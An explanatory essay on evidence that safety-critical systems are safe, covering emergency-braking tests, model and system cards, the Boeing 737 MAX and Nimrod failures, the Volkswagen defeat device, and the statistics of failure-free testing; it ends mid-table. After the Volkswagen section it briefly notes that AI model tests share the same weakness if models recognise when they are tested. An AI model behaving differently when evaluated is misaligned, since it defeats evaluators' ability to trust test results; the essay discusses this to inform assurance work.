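# Architecture, testing and documentation as evidence that safety-critical AI is safe

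## What separates a claim about a system from a record of what it did?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property. Standard examples are aircraft flight controls, railway signalling and nuclear reactor shutdown equipment. Software that learns from data now does some safety-critical work too, for instance in cars. The people who build, buy and regulate these systems need a reason to trust them before anything has gone wrong, and engineers call the work of supplying that reason assurance. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely. Bloomfield and Rushby want "rarely" to be given as a number, such as once in a million occasions on which the system has to act.

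AI developers publish a lot about the safety of their products. Some of it describes how a system should behave, and some records how the system behaved when somebody checked. The two often look alike. The difference is easier to see in a simpler machine, the automatic emergency brake in a car.

### One brake, four pieces of writing

An automatic emergency brake uses cameras, radar or lasers to measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and it applies the brakes when a collision looks likely.

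Honda's manual says, on the page *About Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)*, that the system "is designed to alert you" to a possible collision and to help reduce speed, avoid collisions and make them less severe. It also warns that the system "does not prevent collisions nor stop the vehicle automatically". A reader can learn from this what Honda's engineers were aiming at and that the driver has to stay ready to brake, but not how often the system works. A brake that failed half the time could still be "designed to" do these things. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, gives drivers a more specific warning that these systems may not work in heavy rain or snow, dense fog, strong sunlight, at night or on curved roads, which is useful but also doesn't include how often they fail.

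Now suppose the developer has a test report showing that, on a dry track, a named model approached a dummy car at 25 mph and slowed by 10 mph before hitting it at 15 mph. Somebody checked this, so a reader may believe that this car did this on that track. Despite the collision, the result would have satisfied the braking test in a voluntary commitment that 20 carmakers made in 2016. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute that US car insurers fund, gives the terms: a car had to slow by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current cars do much better. A far stricter federal rule, which has yet to take effect, will require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. In a press release of November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department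 Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA wrote that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. The claim "this car has automatic emergency braking" is therefore true of cars that brake very differently.

A log from the road records what happened in ordinary use. One car's log might show the speed at which the brakes came on and whether the car stopped in time. With logs from enough cars, an analyst can calculate rates. The *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, pairs carmakers' equipment data with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. MITRE (2025) reported 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes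 for vehicles with automatic emergency braking. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a vehicle, it was only 9%. These figures reflect real drivers and real weather, which no test track can offer. But they pool many makes, so they don't tell a buyer how well a particular model performs. Police crash reports also leave out needless braking that didn't lead to a crash, and NHTSA is now asking for data on it.

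The last item, from *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024), is a proof about a program that keeps a car from running into the car in front. The program calculates where each car would come to rest. It detects danger when *p* + *s* ≥ *P* + *S*, where *p* and *s* are the follower's position and stopping distance, and *P* and *S* are the leader's. This means the follower would stop at or beyond the leader's stopping point. Checking software confirmed, typically in under 1.3 seconds on a laptop, that no run of the program within the model ends in a collision. In one respect this is better than any test, because it covers every combination of speed and distance in the model, while a test covers only a sample.

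A safety proof applies only to the model it was proved in. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a steady rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, that is 39 metres. If a wet road halves the braking, it is 78 metres. A proof that assumes 39 metres is still mathematically valid, but on the wet road the car could hit the one in front. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) analyses a braking system on the assumptions that the response delay is negligible and that the friction coefficient is 1. The proof in *ScenicProver* (2025) relies on guarantees from sensor manufacturers and on an accurate speedometer, and its laser sensor can return too short a distance in rain or snow. Both papers state these assumptions, so a reader knows what to check. Tools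 exist for that checking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) derives monitors from a formal model of safe driving distances and uses them to measure how closely simulated cars agree with it.

All four items are pieces of writing, including the test report and the proof. Honda's sentence differs from the other three because nobody had to check anything to write it. The useful distinction is between asserting something and recording a check, though a single document can do both. If the check consists of observing an identified version of a system under stated conditions, the result is a record of behaviour. The proof is also strong evidence, but it isn't a record of behaviour because it didn't involve observing a moving car.

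### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

A claim is a statement that a system has some property. Evidence is an observation, measurement, test result or proof that bears on the claim. An argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claim, and it is the part people most easily leave out.

A developer might claim that a car will not hit a stationary vehicle at any speed up to 62 mph, by day and on a dry road, and offer as evidence a record of forty successful stops from 25 mph. The claim and the record may both be true, but the record gives the claim little support. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so from 62 mph the car needs about six times as much road, and its sensors have to detect the obstacle from about six times as far away. Anyone relying on the forty stops has to explain why the sensors would manage that, and trying to write the explanation down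 is a good way to find out if they don't have one.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe what goes wrong when claims, evidence or a sound argument is missing. Claims without evidence give baseless confidence. If there are no claims to test, testing is unfocused and can satisfy a procedure without informing any decision. When there are claims and evidence but no sound argument, the system appears to be assured, but nobody has examined the inference from the evidence to the claims. This last case worries them most for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools along the way. Testers always work with a particular copy of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. Someone has to show, in the argument, that each of these matches the system in use.

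A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the argument as a hierarchy with one claim at the top, in which each claim rests on smaller claims or directly on evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system leaves service. How well safety cases work in practice is disputed.

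A requirement states what effects a system must or must never have on the world, such as that a car must not hit the vehicle ahead. A specification describes how the system will achieve this, for example by giving the projected gap at which the computer commands full braking. Verification means checking that the system meets its requirements and specification, while validation means checking that the requirements are right for the real world. If the requirement mentions only vehicles, a braking system can pass verification and still fail to stop for a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. They regard the assumptions about a system's surroundings as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the job.

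A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Safety equipment can create hazards of its own. For example, an emergency brake could stop a car hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. A fault is a defect in the system, while a failure is a departure from the required behaviour. If a line of code wrongly discards radar echoes from stationary objects, that fault can go unnoticed for years in moving traffic, and the failure occurs only when the car meets a parked lorry. A record without failures is therefore weaker evidence that a system has no faults than it may seem. Failures can also happen when every part works as required but the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw.

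### The documents that come with AI systems

The best-known document of this kind in AI is the model card, a short account that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They envisaged a page or two, and pointed to the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components. They worried that people discovered systematic errors only after a model was in use. For example, the researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. A model card was meant to discourage unsuitable uses and to report test results separately for groups of people, by age, sex or skin type and by combinations of these.

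One sample model card describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "Intended Use" section lists fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles onto pictures. The card also reports measured error rates, which show that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling more often than its results for other groups would suggest. The format deliberately combines statements of intention with records of behaviour like these error rates, which is fine as long as readers don't give the intentions the authority of the measurements.

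System cards describe a model together with the product around it, including its filters, interface and connections to other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work at Meta on "system-level transparency", which located risk in the whole system and not in the model alone. Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users, among other things, how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they show. OpenAI and Anthropic also use the name "system cards" for their reports on new models, which cover abilities, risks and safety tests, some of which outside evaluators ran.

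Safety frameworks are company policies that set out which severe risks the company tracks and what it will do about them. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). A policy mostly describes intentions. Laws also require technical files, which a developer prepares for a regulator, and may require the tests behind them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols.

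Developers write most of these documents about their own products and have a motive to present them favorably. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem and recommends outside audits as one remedy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy relies on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they considered cards one tool among many.

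### Telling strong evidence from weak

Faced with a test result in any of these documents, a reader can ask six things about it.

A test result describes the version that was tested, and other versions may behave differently. Mitchell and colleagues published results for two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such terms more evenly. A sentence about "the toxicity program" could therefore be true of one version and false of the other. Many researchers generalize even more broadly. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published tests of language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category from tests of specific models.

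A record of what a system did includes the conditions of the test. For a brake, these are speed, light and road surface, and for a language model, they are the settings. Some models can reason at length before they answer, which can change the result a good deal. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed whether the testers had switched the reasoning on, and only 18.4% of all the full-text articles gave the date of the test.

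*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. That party was often not the developer, and on safety benchmarks developer-only reporting was rare, at 0.8%. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Different settings or chance may explain many of these gaps, but a reader who had only one of the scores would not know that the gap existed.

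A claim that a system works correctly depends on the standard of correctness, which for a brake could be losing 10 mph or avoiding contact. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a developer who reports that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a benchmark. To judge that figure, a reader needs the prompts, the scoring rules and the method for deciding what counts as a refusal. To conclude that the model is "safe enough", the reader also needs a threshold and a reason for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues judge that developers typically leave out the reason. Whether it is tolerable for the model to answer the other 6% depends on what those answers would help someone do.

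Outsiders usually cannot repeat a test from its published record. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For most tests they looked for only two settings, the limit on the length of the answer and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into it. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. The scores may well be right, but an outsider cannot confirm them by repeating the test.

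Evidence about a system may no longer apply after the system changes. A new windscreen can shift a car's camera, and a software update can alter when the brake comes on. An AI agent that stores memories from its work can change without any update, and Richard and colleagues point out that it is then no longer quite the system that the testers examined. Model cards offer little help with this problem. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from guidelines on AI ethics. All ten cards had something on the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none explained how the developers would keep the model accurate over time.

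## What happens when a safety document is wrong, and what are documents still needed for?

Boeing changed the software of its 737 MAX airliner during development without fully updating the safety analysis, and two of the planes later crashed. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

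### How MCAS worked and how it grew

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737 model. The US accident investigators at the NTSB explain in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the new engines and their housings tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, gets too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered this nose-up tendency by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

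The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose. MCAS used one of them at a time, alternating from flight to flight. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a more cautious version that Boeing had already built for a military tanker. It used two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, Boeing added MCAS to an existing single-channel system, and its hazard assessment did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to need a second sensor. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". When the question of faulty data came up again in June 2016, another engineer replied that MCAS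 would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on the accident flights.

Official documents confirm press reports that Boeing raised the limit on a single MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. The House Committee's staff traced the 0.6-degree limit to a Boeing requirements sheet from July 2015 and the 2.5-degree limit to one from March 2016. Indonesia's investigators give the same figures and add, in a passage quoted in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019), that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment specified. Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and conditions that airliners rarely meet. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too.

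MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would reach the old limit in a little over two seconds and the new limit of 2.5 degrees in a little over nine. The recorders from the accident flights show that the first movements lasted nine and ten seconds. The limit applied to each command separately. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so two commands that nobody countered could add up to 5 degrees. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

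### The assessments that stayed behind

After the crashes, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, convened an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces MCAS through successive revisions of its software requirements. Boeing analysed the failures of Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that the low-speed addition didn't require an updated analysis because it considered high speed the critical case.

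The NTSB notes that Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and that the hazard rating stayed the same. It is less clear how much those sessions covered. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator work included a false activation up to the maximum MCAS could command. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or repeated activations. Either way, the written analysis described an earlier version of the software than the one airlines flew.

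A second analysis had a subtler gap. Boeing had studied what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave a false reading. The result was already catastrophic, so Boeing saw no need to update the study when it added MCAS. As a result, nobody used the study to examine the seemingly milder case that occurred on both accident flights, in which one sensor was wrong and the other was fine.

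### Four seconds to react

The danger of a false activation depended on how quickly pilots would deal with it. Boeing assumed they would take about four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move just over one degree, so it rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support those numbers. The three-second figure goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

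For less usual flight conditions, Boeing used the stricter rating "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. To meet it, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. The system's own failure probability could then be as high as 10⁻⁴, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The panel thought the 10⁻³ figure was meant to help choose flight tests, not to be used in this calculation.

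Boeing also had its own evidence about reaction times. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its pilots, working with a colleague, reacted to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the outcome "catastrophic", because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing repeated this result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA about it, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so. A couple of simulator runs can't show how often airline pilots would be slow, but one slow test pilot is enough to make four seconds look unsafe as an upper limit.

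The simulator sessions were also easier than a real failure. Boeing's testers moved the stabiliser directly and watched how pilots responded. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that the tests included none of these warnings. The four-second figure was therefore an assumption about pilots dealing with one problem, while the accident crews had several at once.

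### Why nobody saw the whole function

Boeing certified the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, and many of the documents it submitted were revisions of documents for the older model. The description of MCAS was split across several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

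Some Boeing employees also wanted MCAS to be inconspicuous. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", and the participants agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. The Democratic staff who wrote the House report conceded that this description was technically accurate. Boeing says that it told regulators about the expansion many times and that FAA personnel saw the expanded MCAS in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, since the panel complained that the information went in fragments to groups that were not in contact with each other.

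On the morning of 30 March 2016, two Boeing executives approved the expanded version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. One of the two executives, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

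The Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that a significant misunderstanding of MCAS still resulted.

### Would better paperwork have prevented the crashes?

If Boeing had put everything about MCAS into one clear, current document, FAA engineers would have seen the single sensor, the 2.5 degrees and the repeated activations on adjacent pages. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the engineers' involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The documentation failures mattered a good deal because they took away other people's chance to object.

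But the document would still have described a dangerous aircraft. The rating of "major" rested on an untested assumption about pilots, and it meant that nobody had to provide a second sensor or limit the total movement. These were failures in the requirements, and even perfect record-keeping would not have corrected them. An engineer could have checked MCAS against every requirement that followed from the rating and found nothing wrong.

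The architecture was also at fault, because a bad reading from one vane could move the aircraft's tail unchecked. The FAA (2020) required changes to correct this before the MAX could fly again. The software now compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. It also stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the elevator, the hinged surface that moves when they pull on the column. These protections work even if the crew doesn't know about MCAS.

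The months between the crashes were a rough test of correcting the documents alone. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included cutting off the electric motor that moves it. The recorder data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did cut it off. By then the stabiliser had moved so far that the forces on the tail made the manual wheel hard to turn, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020). The crew switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The procedure could work if the crew used it in time. A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the flight before the first crash, used the same switches and landed safely.

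### A safety case with the hazards left open

Boeing's analysis lagged behind a changing design, but the safety case for the British Nimrod went wrong when the aircraft had hardly changed for years. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaping fuel had most likely reached a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. Designers had introduced the danger in three steps: the original duct in about 1969, an extra cooling system in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989.

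The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards of this kind. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished in 2004, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and many entries contained little beyond a recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made clear to its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards on what he considered an unrealistic basis. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, gave its support without having read the reports.

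Haddon-Cave put much of this down to a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Because people had already settled on that conclusion, the analysis became paperwork. He judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and produced by the people who run the equipment.

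### An accurate record of the wrong behaviour

In both of these failures, someone had skipped the analysis or done it badly. But in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the measurements were accurate. US regulators ran cars through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, and the company's diesel cars met the limit for nitrogen oxide pollution. Anyone who repeated the test would have got the same result.

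*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), by Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary routes. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the instruments or diesel engines in general. Volkswagen at first offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update. Californian regulators tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution, and in September 2015 the company admitted the cause.

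The engine software contained a "defeat device". According to the notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued that month, the device used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a test was under way. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back at other times. Contag, Li and colleagues later analysed the code in *How They Did It* (2017) and found that it compared the distance driven over time with the known profiles of official tests. The manufacturer's documentation called the result an "acoustic condition", as if it had to do with engine noise.

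The laboratory record was accurate, but using it to judge the car on the road assumed that the car would behave the same way there as on the test rollers, and it did not. A few drives with different instruments exposed the difference, which repeating the standard test would not have done. Tests of AI models have the same weakness if the models can recognise when someone is testing them.

### Do safety cases make people argue themselves into confidence?

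The Nimrod inquiry gave critics of safety cases their best example. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, set out the main objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so and give less weight to signs that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by testing other sets of three. Most tried only sets that fitted their first guess, and just six named the rule (any three increasing numbers) without first announcing a wrong one.

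Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. They should start from the accidents they need to prevent and work out how each could happen. They should do this early enough to change the design, because an argument written after the design is complete can at best justify it.

That is a serious criticism, but I doubt that it applies only to safety cases.

Boeing assessed MCAS by listing hazards, which is much closer to the approach Leveson recommends, but its assessment showed the same bias. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had the impression that Boeing used its hazard reports to document a design it had already chosen. When engineers met in June 2016 to discuss a false sensor reading, they recorded "No need to redesign" in the minutes.

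Defenders of safety cases accept that bias is a danger and try to design the method to resist it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that the argument should include the reasons to doubt it, known as defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, where a defeater would be that the wind may be stronger or more turbulent higher up. Somebody then has to answer the doubt with evidence, change the design or claim, or openly accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also want reviewers to construct counter-arguments, and they say the process should stop only when no credible doubt remains that could overturn the conclusion.

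They apply a similar test to evidence, which should help to distinguish a claim from its opposite as well as agree with it. One measure they recommend is log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)], which compares how probable the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true and if it were false. For example, the claim might be that airline crews will counter a false MCAS activation in time. With invented numbers, a simulator session without alarms might go well with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false, because it leaves out the alarms that would slow the crews down. The ratio inside the log is about 1.06, so a good result barely supports the claim. With the alarms included, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.20, which gives a ratio of 4.5, and a good result would be useful evidence for the claim.

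Formal defeaters might have helped at Boeing. The email of December 2015 was in effect a defeater, and under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules it would have stayed in the argument until someone produced evidence to answer it. A colleague's assurance that MCAS would shut down should not have counted. But the people who closed the matter in 2016 could have closed a formal defeater just as easily. Much therefore depends on who challenges the argument, and the case of the Nimrod's independent adviser shows that a contract for independent review doesn't guarantee one.

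Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found the practice of recording doubts ad hoc and inconsistent. They derived 16 things a record should contain, including who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerned, why someone dismissed it and what risk remains. They tried their format on two case studies but left studies with users for later, so nobody yet knows whether it makes engineers more critical or only adds paperwork.

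There is little evidence that safety cases of any kind improve safety. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). They found plausible benefits, such as making engineers' reasoning visible, but the support came largely from experience and expert opinion. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, identified faulty reasoning in three published safety arguments, which at least shows that outsiders can find errors once an argument is written down.

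Comparing accident rates before and after a safety-case law doesn't settle the question either. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so any improvement could have come from either change. Serious accidents are also so rare that a controlled comparison would take a very long time, which is as much a problem for Leveson's methods as for safety cases. On present evidence, a safety case is a reasonable way to expose an argument to criticism, but having one is little evidence that anyone has criticized the argument.

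### What engineers cannot do without documents

The computer scientist David Parnas spent decades arguing that software engineers write too few useful documents. In *Precise Documentation* (2011), he distinguishes between describing the properties a product has and stating the properties it must have. Without stated requirements, a tester has no standard for judging whether a result is right.

On the accident flights, Boeing's MCAS software did what its designers had programmed it to do. The House Committee could still conclude that the dives violated Boeing's internal design requirements for MCAS, because Boeing had written those requirements down.

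Parnas and Jan Madey showed how to make requirements precise enough to check in *Functional Documents for Computer Systems* (1995). They separate four sets of quantities: those in the world that the system monitors, the inputs the software receives, the outputs it sends, and the quantities in the world that it controls. For MCAS these are the true angle of attack, the sensor reading, the command and the position of the stabiliser. One relation, IN, describes how the sensors turn the world into inputs. SOF describes the software, and OUT describes how its commands affect the world. NAT contains what nature allows, and REQ what the requirements permit. The system is acceptable if

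NAT ∩ (IN · SOF · OUT) ⊆ REQ

In words, everything that can physically happen when sensors, software and machinery work in sequence must be something the requirements permit.

Anyone writing out IN has to consider what a faulty sensor does. On the Lion Air flight, one sensor read about 20 degrees too high. Suppose that MCAS must act when the true angle is 25 degrees and must not act when it is 5. A reading of 25 could come from a sound sensor at a true angle of 25 degrees or from the faulty one at 5. Software that receives only this reading has to respond the same way in both cases, so however well it is written, it must break the requirement in one of them. The designer has to add information, such as a second sensor, or give up the requirement that MCAS always acts when needed. A reviewer could discover this on paper, years before a flight test, provided that someone had written down what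 the sensor might do.

Omissions are hard to see in ordinary prose, because a missing case leaves no gap on the page. Parnas preferred tables, in which each possible condition has its own cell. A reader can check that the conditions cover every possibility, and an empty cell is easy to notice. Canada's nuclear regulator used this approach, with Parnas as a consultant, for the computers that shut down the reactors at the Darlington power station in Ontario. One group made tables from the requirements. A second made tables from the code without consulting the requirements, a third compared the two sets, and a fourth audited the work. The process was slow and delayed the station's licence, but it let the regulator compare what the software had to do with what its code would do.

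Documents also preserve decisions. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), Parnas and Paul Clements admit that nobody designs software in an orderly way from start to finish. They recommend writing the documents as though someone had, much as mathematicians publish a tidy proof and not their first attempts. They say designers should still record the alternatives they rejected and why, and mark where missing information belongs.

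Investigators may have to reconstruct a safety decision if the reasoning behind it isn't formally recorded. In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing said its reasoning for treating repeated MCAS activations as no worse than a single one was "not documented in formal certification" records. It cited an email summarising a June 2016 meeting as the source. The House Committee reconstructed the decision from an estimated 600,000 pages obtained from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

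## How much can testing alone prove?

A written requirement lets a tester judge each result, but the tester still has to decide how many good results are enough. If a system is allowed to fail only very rarely, that number is enormous. This is the main reason aircraft engineers study how flight software works as well as testing it.

### What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that one trial has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* clean trials can ask how large *p* could be before such a run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of *p* for which

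(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a failure-free run of this length can't establish that.

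If *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*n* at 99%. Supporting the claim that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, at 99% confidence, therefore takes 4,603 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts and finds no harmful answers. The upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is then 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the public sends the chatbot a million prompts a day, the test result is compatible with up to 300 harmful answers a day. Testing a million prompts without finding a harmful answer would lower that to three a day. To support a claim of less than one harmful answer a year, the developer would need to test about 1.1 billion prompts without finding one.

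### Why aircraft need a billion hours

US guidance for airliners treats a failure as catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such a failure must be so unlikely that engineers do not expect it in the whole service life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights for a modern airliner, averaging about 90 minutes each. The aircraft may therefore fly around a billion hours in total, so the failure rate has to be below about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour.

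By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to run the system for three billion hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails at most once per billion hours on average. One copy running day and night would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. They assumed that a program receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, so the chance of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). As their target they took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours on average. That is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing several copies at once shortens the expected wait for the first failure in proportion:

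| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

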